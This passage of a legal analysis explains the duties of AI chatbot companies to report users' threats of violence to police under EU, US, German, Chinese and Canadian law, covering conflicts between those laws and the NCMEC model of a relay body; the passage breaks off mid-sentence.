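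A company must report once it "becomes aware" of information that gives rise to a suspicion. Recitals are explanatory passages that guide how courts read the Act. In the text published by the Council of the EU, Recital 56 describes how a company can become aware through a notice someone sends it or through its own voluntary measures. The word "voluntary" suggests that Article 18 doesn't require companies to search for such information. The recital adds that the Act gives them no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes.

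It is less clear whether a company is aware of a threat that only its software has flagged. The recital requires information that reasonably justifies a suspicion, given everything relevant that the company knows. A classifier's flag alone will seldom meet that standard, but a reviewer's conclusion that the user seems serious probably will.

Article 18 requires only a suspicion, which is much less than the imminent and credible risk that OpenAI looks for. It doesn't mention imminence, and it covers offences that have already happened. OpenAI's test could miss a user who plausibly confesses to poisoning his wife last year. He may pose no imminent risk to anyone, but the company may still have to report him.

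The offence must involve a threat to someone's life or safety. The Act doesn't list the offences that qualify, though the recital gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples. The user's message doesn't have to be a crime itself. In the Florida case, it was debatable whether a threat typed to a chatbot counts as a threat in law, but Article 18 also applies when an offence is likely to take place, and a murder that a user is planning would be such an offence.

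The company must report "promptly", or "without delay" in the recital's wording. Neither phrase sets a limit in hours, although EU lawmakers have set such limits elsewhere. *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021), on terrorist content, gives a company one hour to obey a removal order, and Eurojust's guide describes an eight-hour limit for handing over electronic evidence in an emergency. A company would probably still be prompt if it took twenty minutes to read a conversation properly, but probably not if it left a clear threat until Monday.

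### Which member states are concerned

The report goes to the police or judicial authorities of the member state "concerned". Eurojust quotes the Act's definition, which covers any member state where:

- the suspected offence took place, is taking place or is likely to take place;
- the suspected offender lives or currently is;
- the victim lives or currently is.

Neither nationality nor the location of the servers counts. In the earlier example of a Brazilian in Portugal who threatens a Canadian in Japan through a service hosted in Ireland, Portugal is the only member state concerned. The member states that the Act treats as concerned are roughly those whose police could prevent an attack, so the Act comes close to the test of alerting whoever can stop it, though it doesn't rank those states.

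Because the definition includes residence, a company can't rely on an IP address alone. If a man who lives in Lyon writes a threat while on a work trip to Bangkok, his IP address may point to Thailand, but France is still a country concerned because he lives there.

Several states can be concerned at once. Suppose a man who lives in Belgium is working in Luxembourg this week and threatens a woman in Germany. All three states meet the definition. Article 18 refers to the "Member State or Member States concerned", which most naturally means that the company must tell all of them. A company might argue that telling one is enough, since the definition joins its three grounds with "or", but if it then alerted only Luxembourg, the woman might get no warning from anyone in Germany.

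If the company can't identify a state concerned "with reasonable certainty", it must inform Europol (the Union's police agency), the police of the member state where it is established or has its legal representative, or both. A company based outside the Union must appoint such a representative in a member state where it offers its services. A Californian company with a representative in Dublin could therefore report to the Irish police. If the Brazilian farmer had been French, OpenAI could not have met the duty by telling only the FBI.

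The Act doesn't define "reasonable certainty" as a percentage. In one of the invented examples above, there was a 54% chance that the user was in the Netherlands, which few people would call reasonably certain. But the company doesn't need to locate everyone involved. If it knows that the intended victim lives in Ghent but not where the user is, Belgium already counts as a country concerned, and the company should report there.

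### Who receives the report

The service then has to find the right office to contact. The *Points of Contact (PoC) Directory of responsible authorities under Article 18 DSA* (2024), on the website of Lithuania's communications regulator, RRT, lists contacts for all 27 member states and Europol. It is far more useful than a general promise to notify "law enforcement", but the entries vary a great deal.

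| Member state | Who receives the report | Hours or instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Internet unit of the federal computer crime police | Weekdays 7:00 to 17:00, with another address for nights and weekends and an emergency line |
| Croatia | Counter-terrorism police, or the State Attorney's Office | Police line open day and night |
| France | PHAROS, a unit of the national judicial police | Email address only |
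| Ireland | International liaison section of the national police | Open day and night |
| Malta | National police | After an emergency email, telephone the on-call cybercrime officer |
| Netherlands | National police | Email, with 112 as the only telephone number |
| Romania | A prosecutor's office, or the national police | No hours given |
| Sweden | National police | Mention Article 18 in the subject line of the email |

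Cyprus, Hungary and Italy also list 24-hour desks, but most entries give no hours. A company that emails a report of a threat on a Saturday night may not know whether anyone will read it before Monday. The only telephone number in the Dutch entry can't be used from San Francisco.

Some of the listed units specialise in other kinds of work. Czechia's contact point is for counter-terrorism, and several countries use the office that handles international police cooperation. Staff in these units may have to forward a report of a threat against a former girlfriend to the local police, which takes time.

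Under Article 18, companies may notify Europol only when they can't identify the state concerned with reasonable certainty, so they can't use it as a single contact for every European case.

The directory dates from 9 December 2024, and police forces reorganise and change their numbers. A company should test the contacts in advance and record who answers at night.

### How reporting works in Germany

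Germany's BKA runs an online portal for companies that have a duty to report. A company first registers the email addresses of its staff or responsible team and waits for the BKA to confirm access. It is wiser to do this before finding a threat, although the BKA also accepts reports by email.

In the first field on the form, the company marks whether the report is a "threat case", meaning that someone's life or safety is at risk and harm is reasonably probable in the foreseeable future. A report about the man who says he poisoned his wife last year might not be a threat case, but a report about a man who says he will poison his wife next week would be. The company then chooses a type of crime: terrorism, hate crime, sexual offences against children, human trafficking, violence or "other".

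At a minimum, the BKA wants the facts and their time, the user's name or account identifier with any other user information held, the IP address if available, and a reference number for follow-up questions. The full form has room for much more, including:

- the user's real name, date of birth, email address and telephone number;
- the IP address and port number used for the upload, for registration and most recently;
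- the exact time of the upload in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), down to the second;
- screenshots, videos and other files, with a description of the context.

The form has a field for the content's web address, which suits a public post, but a private chatbot conversation may have no address that the police can open. The company would then have to attach the transcript and explain it.

The portal is not for emergencies. The BKA tells people to dial 110, the German police number, in an emergency, but that is little help to a reviewer abroad. The directory lists an ordinary telephone number for the BKA but not the hours when it is answered. A foreign company should find out those hours before it needs to report an attack planned for the same evening.

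Suicide is not an offence under German law, so in Germany's case Article 18 doesn't require companies to report users who say they will kill themselves. The BKA still accepts such reports through the portal, under "other", but they are voluntary, and a company would need a separate reason to share something so private. The portal would also be the wrong place to report someone who has just taken an overdose, because that person needs an ambulance.

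### The separate rule for terrorist content

An older duty covers terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life. Article 14(5) of the European Union's terrorist-content regulation has required companies to report such content since June 2022.

| | Article 18 of the Digital Services Act | Article 14(5) of the terrorist-content regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Hosting services | Hosting services that make users' content available to the public |
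| Trigger | Suspected offence that threatens life or safety | Terrorist content involving an imminent threat to life |
| Timing | Promptly | Promptly |
| Recipient | Police or judicial authorities in the states concerned | Authorities that investigate and prosecute crimes in the states concerned |
| If the state is unknown | Police in the company's home state within the Union, Europol, or both | The home state's contact point for the regulation, and Europol |

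The regulation excludes email and private messaging, and defines public content as content available to a potentially unlimited number of people. An ordinary conversation between one user and a chatbot doesn't fit that definition. The rule could apply if a user publishes the conversation, or if the chatbot operates in public on a social network.

The two fallbacks also differ in a way that could cause delay. Under Article 14(5), a company that can't identify the state concerned must notify the contact point that its home state has set up for the regulation, which may not be a police unit. According to Tech Against Terrorism, which advises online services on terrorist content, Austria's contact point in June 2023 was in the office that supports its media regulator, and Romania's was its telecoms regulator. A company with its representative in Vienna would therefore have reported an imminent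 attack to staff who normally deal with broadcasters. The regulation also requires the company to inform Europol, which reduces the danger.

In Germany, if a company has to notify the BKA under Article 14(5), the BKA doesn't require a second report under Article 18.

### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

ChatGPT may count as a hosting service, although the definition was not written with chatbots in mind. A hosting service stores information that its users provide, at their request. ChatGPT keeps users' past conversations and uploaded files so that they can return to them, which looks much like storage at their request. It usually shows this material to nobody else, but that may not matter. According to *Recital DSA 50*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the relevant passage, hosting services "typically" give other users access to what they store, so sharing is common but not essential.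 Eurojust counts cloud storage as hosting, and people use it for files they never share.

The argument against treating a chatbot as a hosting service is that the user asks it for an answer, and the company stores his words only as a by-product. The model also writes half of the conversation. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II* reproduces another recital, under which hosts' legal protection for their users' material does not cover information from the service itself. That recital concerns liability rather than reporting, but it shows that a chatbot's answers don't fit easily into the idea of hosting.

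For threats, the user's own words matter most, so the status of the chatbot's answers matters less than it would in a defamation dispute. A consumer chatbot that saves conversations for its users is therefore probably a hosting service for what they type. The case is weaker for a temporary chat that the user can't reopen, and weaker still for a provider whose model only processes text for a deployer's app. There, the deployer stores the conversation for the user, so the Article 18 duty may fall on a small counselling company that doesn't know about it.

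A chatbot with a popular search function might have to report as a search engine, even if its ordinary conversations do not count as hosting. The BKA's guidance includes very large online search engines among the companies that must report. The Commission designates these once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union.

A company should find out early whether it has a duty under Article 18, because that affects where it can send a report. The BKA's portal is only for companies that have this duty. Other companies, like members of the public, are supposed to contact their local police or a local online police station, but a company in San Francisco has no local police in Germany. The BKA refers companies that are unsure to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator that supervises the Act.

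### Will companies report too much?

The European Commission consulted companies, authorities and others on Article 18 from 18 November 2025 to 9 January 2026, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation* (2026), published on 18 March. It asked which parts of the process needed clarifying, which offences national law brings within the article, and how companies identify the state concerned. In the questionnaire, the Commission acknowledged that Article 18 remains open to interpretation on matters such as the offences and the information that companies must send.

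The software trade association BSA objected in its reply, *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026), that the open-ended wording forces companies to learn the criminal law of 27 countries. It asked when a company "becomes aware" of something, which authority to notify in a cross-border case, and whether an offence from many months ago still counts. It warned that automated tools flag large volumes of material with too little context to show where or when a crime might occur. BSA argued that without clearer rules, companies will report too much or report the same case to several countries.

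BSA represents companies that would benefit from a narrower duty, and its point about 27 criminal laws is somewhat exaggerated. Murder is a crime in every member state. The difficult cases are those such as hate speech or helping someone to die, on which national laws differ. BSA is right about the incentive, though. A company can be fined for failing to report, while Article 18 contains no penalty for reporting an innocent person. Data-protection law discourages unnecessary reports, but a nervous legal department may still decide that reporting is safer.

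Chatbot companies currently refer few cases to police. Even if all of OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in the third quarter of 2026 had concerned the European Union, each member state would have received seven or eight on average. But OpenAI selected those cases with a stricter test than reasonable suspicion. If it reported every reasonable suspicion, the total could be far higher, and police would have to find the serious threats among many more that were made in anger or written as fiction.

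The BKA's guidance addresses part of the industry's complaint. Companies make the first judgement about whether there is a threat, and staff who can't classify a case should choose "other". The guidance also removes some duplication. BSA complained that American law may stop companies from sending information about child sexual abuse material to foreign authorities, but if a company has already reported the material to the American centre for missing and exploited children, the BKA needs only the number of that report. None of this reduces the number of reports with too little information, which the BKA says hold up its work.

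BSA had less to offer on the choice of country. It left blank the question about good ways to identify the member state concerned.

### A user in France and a victim in Brazil

Suppose a man in Marseille tells a chatbot that he has paid someone to kill his business partner in São Paulo on Thursday. If the chatbot is a hosting service, the provider must promptly tell the French authorities, because the suspected offender is in France. Article 18 doesn't require anyone to tell the Brazilian police, even though the offence and the victim are in Brazil, because the definition covers only member states.

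The French police can question the man and perhaps make him call off the killing, but only the Brazilian police can protect his partner or look for the killer. The French police may well warn Brazil, but Article 18 does not require them to or set a time limit. A company that reported only to France would therefore comply with the article, even though the man's partner might get no warning.

Article 18 doesn't forbid the company from contacting Brazil as well, and with two days left it should try to. But it can't cite Article 18 as its legal basis for doing so. Under the recital, companies should respect other rules that protect people's rights when they inform the police, and European data-protection law limits what they can send abroad.

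If the roles are reversed, and a man in São Paulo threatens someone in Marseille, the company must again tell France, this time because the victim is there. Article 18 again does not require a report to the police who could arrest the man, in this case Brazil's. Likewise, it requires a report to France but not to Switzerland about the man in Geneva who threatens his former partner in Annemasse.

The wording is least clear when both people are outside the Union. If a man in São Paulo threatens his neighbour, no member state is concerned. The fallback probably doesn't apply, because "reasonable certainty" suggests that it is for companies that don't know which member state is involved, and this company knows that none is. Read literally, though, the fallback might apply because the company can't identify a member state concerned, and it would then have to report the threat to the Irish police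 or Europol. The company should contact the Brazilian police, but European law provides no help in finding them.

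## What if one country requires a report that another forbids?

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a company that counts as a hosting service to tell the French police about the man in Marseille who has paid for a killing in São Paulo. If the company is American, US law may forbid it to send his messages to any police force outside the United States, so obeying one law could mean breaking the other.

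Conflicts like this are rarer than they seem, because many of the rules permit a report without requiring one. If one country permits a report and another forbids it, a company can obey both by not reporting, although someone may die as a result. The laws conflict only when one country requires a report, another forbids it, and both rules bind the same person.

A rule that binds one part of a chatbot company may not bind the others, because the company often consists of several legal entities. The parent company in San Francisco may hold the conversations, a subsidiary in Dublin may have the contract with European users, and the employee who reads the threat may work in Munich.

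| Rule | What it does | Whom it binds | Recipients it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 18, Digital Services Act (EU) | Requires a report | Hosting services | Police or judicial authorities of the member state concerned |
| Section 138, Criminal Code (Germany) | Requires a report or, for most listed crimes, a warning | Any individual who credibly learns of the plan | "The authority", or the person under threat |
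| Stored Communications Act (US) | Forbids most disclosure of conversations, but permits it in an emergency | Providers that serve the public | For emergencies, US federal, state and local agencies |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Permits disclosure on conditions and restricts sending data abroad | Companies that control or process personal data | Any recipient |
| Data Security Law, Article 36, and Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 (China) | Forbid disclosure without official approval | Organisations and individuals in China, and companies that handle personal information | Foreign courts and law enforcement |

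### Can an American company warn foreign police?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids communication and computing services from disclosing what their users write. However, § 2702(b)(8) allows a provider to disclose communications "to a governmental entity" if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay (U.S. Code, 2010). A parallel exception, § 2702(c)(4), covers account records, such as a user's name and IP address. Neither exception requires the provider to disclose anything.

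The person in danger can be anywhere, but the recipient must be a governmental entity, which the U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, at § 2711(4), defines as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a political subdivision of a state. The FBI and a county sheriff fit this definition, but the French police do not.

The text makes it fairly clear that the emergency exception doesn't let a provider send conversations to foreign police. In 2006 Congress deleted the words "Federal, State, or local" before "governmental entity" in the exception, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. Someone could read the deletion as opening the exception to foreign governments, but the same statute added the definition in § 2711(4), which made the deleted words unnecessary.

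For account records, the same definition instead allows disclosure. The Act's ban on disclosing these records covers only disclosure to a governmental entity, and § 2702(c)(6) in the U.S. Code confirms that a provider may give them to "any person other than a governmental entity". The French police fall outside the definition, so this Act does not stop the company from giving them the man's name and IP address, even without an emergency.

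One argument against this reading is that in 2018 Congress added § 2702(c)(7), which lets providers give records to a foreign government that has made an order under an agreement with the United States. That provision would seem pointless if providers could already hand over the records. But the ban itself doesn't mention foreign governments, so Congress probably added the provision as a precaution.

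A company can't avoid the ban on disclosing conversations by summarising them. The Act's definition of "contents" includes any information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication, so "He says he will kill his former partner tonight" counts as contents, as the transcript does. The company could give the French police the account details and ask them to ring a named FBI agent immediately, but even a description of the emergency might count as contents.

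These rules may explain why OpenAI's report about the Brazilian farmer and Anthropic's report about the man in South Korea both went through the FBI, which the emergency exception clearly allows. The rules also make OpenAI's promise of direct contacts with Canadian police harder to interpret. O'Leary wrote that these contacts would help the company provide information quickly, but she did not specify whether that information would include conversations. OpenAI may intend to send only account records or rely on another exception, or it may believe that the Act doesn't apply.

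Other exceptions might help. A provider can disclose contents to protect its own rights or property, which could cover a threat to bomb its headquarters but not a threat to a stranger. It can also give a "law enforcement agency" contents that it obtained inadvertently and that appear to concern a crime. The Act doesn't define "law enforcement agency", so foreign police might qualify. But a company that deliberately scans conversations for threats would struggle to argue that it found one inadvertently.

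The Act's consent exception could matter more, since it allows disclosure if either the sender or the intended recipient agrees. A chatbot company may itself be the intended recipient of what its users type. If so, it could consent and send the conversation to anyone. That reading would leave little of the ban, so a court might well reject it.

### Does the Act cover chatbots at all?

Congress wrote the Act decades before chatbots existed. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) writes that companies make referrals under an emergency framework built for email and messaging, and now apply it to material that is unusually intimate and hard to interpret.

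Most specialists who have considered the question think the Act applies. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) points out that for over 20 years American courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though no human is at the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. She concludes that a user's prompts and the model's replies are protected. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) argue from the law's history that a prompt can be a communication even if no second person receives it. Lawyers on a panel described in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

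The US government has acted as if the Act applies. When a Homeland Security agent sought a warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, the affidavit cited the Act. Pfefferkorn suggests treating this as a concession by the government, but admits that the agent may have reused a template for email warrants. She cites no court that has decided whether the Act applies, and Cheon and colleagues also left the question open.

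In July 2024 a California appeal court took a much narrower view of the Stored Communications Act. It held that Snap and Meta fell outside the protections at issue because they could use their customers' content for their own business purposes. Pell and Salgado (2024) argued in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court* that the decision upset decades of settled understanding. California's Supreme Court later agreed to review the decision, so it is weak support for any company's policy. But many chatbot companies train their models on users' conversations, and the same reasoning could exclude them too.

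Users might not want a chatbot to fall outside the Act. Its provider could then warn the French police about a murder, but the Act also wouldn't stop the provider from giving anyone's conversations to any government that asks.

### What European data law permits

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many foreign companies that serve people in the European Union. A company needs a legal ground under Article 6 to pass on a conversation. If the recipient is outside the European Economic Area, the company must also follow the GDPR's rules on international transfers.

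A company that reports to a member state under Article 18 of the Digital Services Act can rely on Article 6(1)(c) of the GDPR, which allows it to use personal data to meet a legal obligation. The obligation has to come from EU or member-state law, so a Canadian reporting law would not count. If no such law requires the report, the company can rely on Article 6(1)(d), which allows it to use data when necessary to protect the "vital interests" of the user or someone else. Reporting a man who is on his way to kill his former partner would plainly qualify.

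In a 2023 case between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial social network can't rely on vital interests to justify processing data in a purely abstract and preventive way. It also held that sharing information with the police to fight crime is not, in principle, a legitimate interest of such a company, which removes another possible legal ground. The case concerned Meta's routine processing of users' data, so the decision doesn't rule out an urgent report about one man, but it provides less support for scanning everyone's conversations to find him.

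Conversations often reveal someone's health, religion or sexuality, and Article 9 of the GDPR imposes extra conditions on using such information. This is a good reason to send the police only the messages about the attack, not months of unrelated private conversation.

Sending data abroad is harder. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment or official decision ordering a company to hand over personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance, though the company may have other grounds for the transfer. Article 48 doesn't obviously apply when a company volunteers a warning, because no foreign authority has ordered it to do anything.

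The company still needs to justify the transfer. The European Commission can approve another country's data protection in advance, but its decision on Canada covers only recipients subject to Canada's private-sector privacy law, so it does not cover the RCMP.

One of the exceptions in Article 49 allows transfers to protect someone's vital interests, but only if the person the data is about is physically or legally unable to consent. This covers a user who has collapsed after an overdose, but not the man in Marseille, who can consent to a report about himself and would presumably refuse.

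The best legal ground for warning Brazil is probably Article 49(1)(d) of the GDPR, which allows transfers for important reasons of public interest. EU or member-state law must recognise the interest, and preventing murder ought to meet that condition. This argument relies on the article's wording, and a cautious company would send only what the Brazilian police need. A last-resort exception for "compelling legitimate interests" is less suitable because the company would have to tell the user about the transfer.

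### Approval from the Chinese authorities

The location of the servers matters a great deal under Chinese law, though it seldom helps a company decide who can prevent an attack. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the relevant Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law imposes the same restriction on companies that handle personal information.

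Neither article has an exception for emergencies or sets a deadline for the authorities to answer. Elsewhere, the Personal Information Protection Law allows companies to use personal information without the user's consent to protect someone's life in an emergency, but a company still needs official approval before it can alert foreign police.

Both articles begin by describing how China handles requests from foreign authorities, so a company could argue that they don't apply to a warning nobody requested. That argument would be risky, because the prohibition itself isn't limited to requests. In serious cases, the Data Security Law allows fines of up to 5 million yuan for the organisation and 500,000 yuan for the individuals directly responsible.

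These rules matter most for Chinese companies with users abroad. An American company with no data or staff in China has little reason to worry about them.

### Germany's duty to report planned crimes

Section 138 of Germany's Criminal Code applies to people in general, not just online services. Anyone who credibly learns of a plan to commit one of the listed crimes must report it while the crime can still be prevented. The list includes murder, manslaughter, hostage-taking, robbery and some kinds of arson, but not ordinary assault. The maximum sentence for deliberately failing to report is five years in prison.

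For most of the listed crimes, someone who knows of the plan can either report it to "the authority" or warn the person under threat. A flatmate who learns of a murder plan can therefore comply by telling the intended victim in time. A warning isn't enough for certain terrorism offences, which must be reported promptly to the authority. Section 139 also exempts people who prevent the crime by other means.

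The duty falls on individuals, because German criminal law punishes people rather than companies. A reviewer in Munich who reads a credible plan for a murder has to act, whatever the employer's policy. Neither software that flags the same conversation nor a company whose staff never read it can commit the offence. It is doubtful whether the duty extends to a reviewer in San Francisco, since a German court would have to find a sufficient link between the reviewer's silence and Germany.

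Section 138 does not specify which authority should receive the report. A reviewer might comply by alerting the FBI if the warning reached German police in time, but that would depend on how quickly the FBI passed it on, so calling the German police directly is much safer.

### New laws since Tumbler Ridge

Canada's main response to the shooting is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the federal government introduced on 10 June 2026. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes new duties for AI chatbots, including crisis intervention, and a new independent regulator. The bill is not yet law. CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking as they urge MPs to pass digital* (2026) reported that a House of Commons committee was still hearing witnesses in November. The bill must still pass both houses after the committee stage, and MediaPolicy.ca's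 *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), published on 5 December, expected changes.

The bill would make companies report their criteria and processes for notifying law enforcement when users pose a risk to others, according to JURIST's *Canada moves to regulate social media and AI chatbots* (2026). This would fill some of the gaps that Cheon and colleagues found in the companies' policies, but the requirement would not itself oblige a company to call the police. JURIST's description also refers to "law enforcement agencies" without specifying a country. If the final text is no more specific, a company might comply by explaining that it sends every report to the FBI.

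The bill defines a chatbot service by what it can do. According to Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, the definition will probably extend to general-purpose assistants and to chatbots inside other companies' products, so the bill could bind deployers as well as providers. The least certain condition is that the system must be able to simulate a sustained human-like relationship with a user. An assistant available only to a company's own staff would probably not qualify.

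In a statement on the bill, the Government of British Columbia (2026) asked for more, including clear, enforceable expectations for identifying and reporting credible threats of violence. The province's attorney general has also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. In CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies equally to technology companies.

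A duty to report would be hard to draft. Emily Laidlaw, a Canadian law professor, told paNOW that the police could not cope if companies had to report every suspicion. Some people suggested a reporting requirement in 2021, when the federal government was considering online safety legislation, but the proposal met significant opposition and did not become law.

Canada's federal private-sector privacy law lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. The law does not limit the recipient to Canadian authorities. The organisation must inform the person the information is about of the disclosure, in writing and without delay.

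Several U.S. states have passed laws on companion chatbots, which Osler compares with Bill C-34. California's law, which predates the shooting, requires operators to have a protocol for directing suicidal users to crisis services, but it doesn't require them to report threats to the police.

Another Californian law from 2025, on the developers of the most advanced AI models, comes closer to naming a recipient. If a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must disclose it within 24 hours to an appropriate authority, such as a police force "with jurisdiction". The developer must work out which force that is. The law defines these incidents as events such as losing control of a model, so an ordinary user's threat would not count.

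American courts could create a duty to warn or report before legislators do. OpenAI faces lawsuits for failing to alert the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Cheon and colleagues describe a proposal to adapt the rule from the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, which requires therapists to take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. Such a duty would focus on the victim rather than on a particular authority, so it could require a company to warn someone abroad. If it required the company to send foreign police a conversation that the Stored Communications Act bars it from disclosing, the federal ban should prevail over the state duty.

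### A conflict that a different recipient solves

Suppose a Chinese company offers a chatbot in Germany. The service doesn't save conversations for its users, so it probably isn't a hosting service covered by Article 18. The company does keep safety logs in Hangzhou. A reviewer in its Munich office reads a credible plan by a man in Hamburg to murder his former wife on Sunday. Section 138 requires the reviewer to act, but Chinese law forbids the company to give the logs to the German police without approval.

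The reviewer can warn the woman, who can then call the police herself. A timely warning to the person under threat satisfies Section 138, and the Chinese articles restrict only disclosure to foreign judicial and law-enforcement bodies. China has other rules on sending personal information abroad, but regulations from March 2024 waive the main approval procedures for emergency transfers needed to protect someone's life.

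The reviewer should tell the intended victim who is threatening her and when and how he plans to attack, but leave out what he told the chatbot about his debts or health. Those details are enough to protect her, and leaving out the rest makes the disclosure easier to justify under the GDPR. This solution fails if the reviewer can't reach her or she doesn't believe the warning.

This would be harder for an American company, because the Stored Communications Act generally forbids it to disclose a conversation to private individuals as well. It could instead send the conversation to the FBI, and give the German police the account details and the name of the FBI agent who has the conversation. The company would probably satisfy Section 138 if the FBI passed on the warning in time.

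Splitting the report may not satisfy Article 18, which requires a hosting service to give the member state all the relevant information it has. The company could instead have its Irish subsidiary hold European users' conversations and make these reports. That is a better solution if the American ban doesn't apply to data held in Ireland, but it is uncertain how far the Act applies to foreign subsidiaries.

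### A conflict that the company cannot solve

Now suppose the Chinese company's service does save its users' conversations, so Article 18 probably applies. On Friday, a user in Hamburg writes that he will shoot people at a street festival the next day. The company must promptly inform the German police, but because it stores the conversation in Hangzhou, Chinese law forbids it to do so without approval.

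Warning someone else would not comply with Article 18. Sending less data wouldn't help either, because Article 36 of the Data Security Law covers data of any kind. Even sending the man's account number would need approval. The company can urgently ask the Chinese authorities for permission, and ask them to alert Germany themselves. If they haven't answered by Saturday morning, the company has to break either Chinese or European law.

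The company should tell the German police, because the deaths it might prevent matter far more than a fine. This is a moral judgement, and it doesn't make the report lawful in China. It is also easier to make from outside China, because the manager in Hangzhou who approves the report may face personal penalties. A company should not leave that decision to a junior employee.

The reviewer in Munich may be able to act alone. Article 36 applies to organisations and individuals in China, so the reviewer could argue that the article doesn't forbid a phone call from Germany. The Chinese authorities could still hold the company responsible.

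The company could have prevented this conflict by storing European users' conversations in Europe, since both Chinese articles apply only to data stored in China. It should consider this when it launches the service, because moving the data after finding a threat could look like an attempt to evade the law.

A company can also avoid the conflict by building a service whose conversations it can't read. Christakis describes a WhatsApp mode, which Meta launched in May 2026, that processes conversations with its AI inside hardware that Meta can't see into. If a company never learns of a threat, it has nothing to report. This design protects users' privacy but gives potential victims no chance of a warning.

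### Comity, blocking statutes and foreign compulsion

When laws conflict, courts can use *comity*, which is respect for another country's laws and interests. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French law against giving evidence to foreign courts did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. It also told judges to consider how important the evidence was, where it came from, whether there was another way to get it, and which countries' interests were at stake.

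Similar reasoning could help a company that reported a murder plot in breach of foreign law. Saving a life is an important interest, and the company may have had no other way to do it. But comity leaves judges considerable discretion, and a Chinese regulator does not have to apply an American test.

A *blocking statute* forbids people from giving certain information to foreign authorities. Richard Salgado, who used to direct Google's work on law-enforcement requests, argues that US law works this way. A paper attached to *Written Testimony of Richard Salgado* (2025) gives the example of Iran ordering Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email. Microsoft could refuse by truthfully explaining that American law forbids it to comply. But the same kind of law creates a problem when the company wants to warn foreign police about a murder.

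Salgado warns that violating a blocking statute can be a felony. The Stored Communications Act itself, however, relies on civil lawsuits when a provider wrongly discloses stored conversations. The financial risk could still discourage a company from sending an urgent report.

Governments can lift these bans by agreement. By June 2025, the United States had agreements with the United Kingdom and Australia and was negotiating with Canada and the European Union. These agreements let American providers hand over conversations when the other government makes a qualifying order. They don't authorise providers to volunteer conversations, so even the British police would have to ask first.

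*Foreign compulsion* is a defence for someone who broke one country's law because another country forced them to. American courts have mainly considered it in competition cases. It generally requires real compulsion, so a German duty to report might support the defence, but a law that merely permits a report would not.

Courts may also be more lenient if a company tried to comply with both laws. In 1958 the US Supreme Court revived a Swiss company's lawsuit, which had been dismissed because the company hadn't produced all the bank records an American court had ordered. Swiss law forbade it to release the rest, and it had made a genuine effort to get permission. An AI company should request approval as soon as it notices such a conflict, record when it asked and what answer it received, and explain why it couldn't wait any longer.

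## Could one international body pass every report to the right place?

A small AI company can't keep tested police contacts for every country, or lawyers who know what it may send to each. It could much more easily send every report to one *relay body*, an organisation that works out which country each report concerns and passes it to the police there.

AI companies have such a body for child sexual abuse but not for threats of violence. It is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit organisation. Since 1998 it has run the CyberTipline, which takes reports from online companies and the public. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. About 77% involved users outside the United States and 9% users inside it, and NCMEC could not tell where the other 14% came from.

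### From an American company to foreign police

Suppose a man in Brazil uploads an abuse image to an American chatbot. Once the company knows about the image, US law requires it to report it to NCMEC, so the company doesn't have to decide which country's police to alert. The company's software usually sends the report, which may include the image, the account details and the IP address he uploaded it from.

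NCMEC then looks for a link to a country, such as an IP address that points to Brazil. It shares the report with that country's designated police agency through an online tool, which officers can use to sort reports and pass them to other forces. For 2024, NCMEC counted 593,695 reports about Brazil and judged that 517,060 contained enough information for the police to act on.

NCMEC has links with police in 170 countries and territories. Where it has no direct link, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, can sometimes pass the report on.

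Quite possibly, nobody at NCMEC will look at the Brazilian report. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, a 2024 Stanford study by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, found that NCMEC concentrated on American cases and sent most other reports abroad automatically. The exceptions were reports it escalated as urgent and reports for countries that paid for their own analyst. US law allows NCMEC to send reports to foreign police but does not require it to.

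Automatic routing has the same weaknesses as any other use of IP addresses. NCMEC acknowledged in *2023 Reports by Country* (2024) that proxies and anonymising services can distort its figures for each country. NCMEC can correct some mistakes later by making a report available to another country when its own analysis or police feedback points there. A relay for threats would need to do this routinely, since the user and the victim are often in different places.

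### Reports without a country

A relay can't choose a country if the company gives it too little information. In 2022, 4% of companies' reports contained too little information for NCMEC to determine where the offence took place, according to NCMEC's *2022 CyberTipline Report*. By 2025 the share was above 10%. NCMEC makes such reports available to federal police in the United States, but it can't refer them to an agency in the place where the child might be.

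AI companies caused a good part of this increase. NCMEC linked 1.5 million of its 2025 reports to generative AI, and more than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon's AI division, which had found suspected abuse images in data for training models. They contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. They made up about 5% of all the reports that companies sent:

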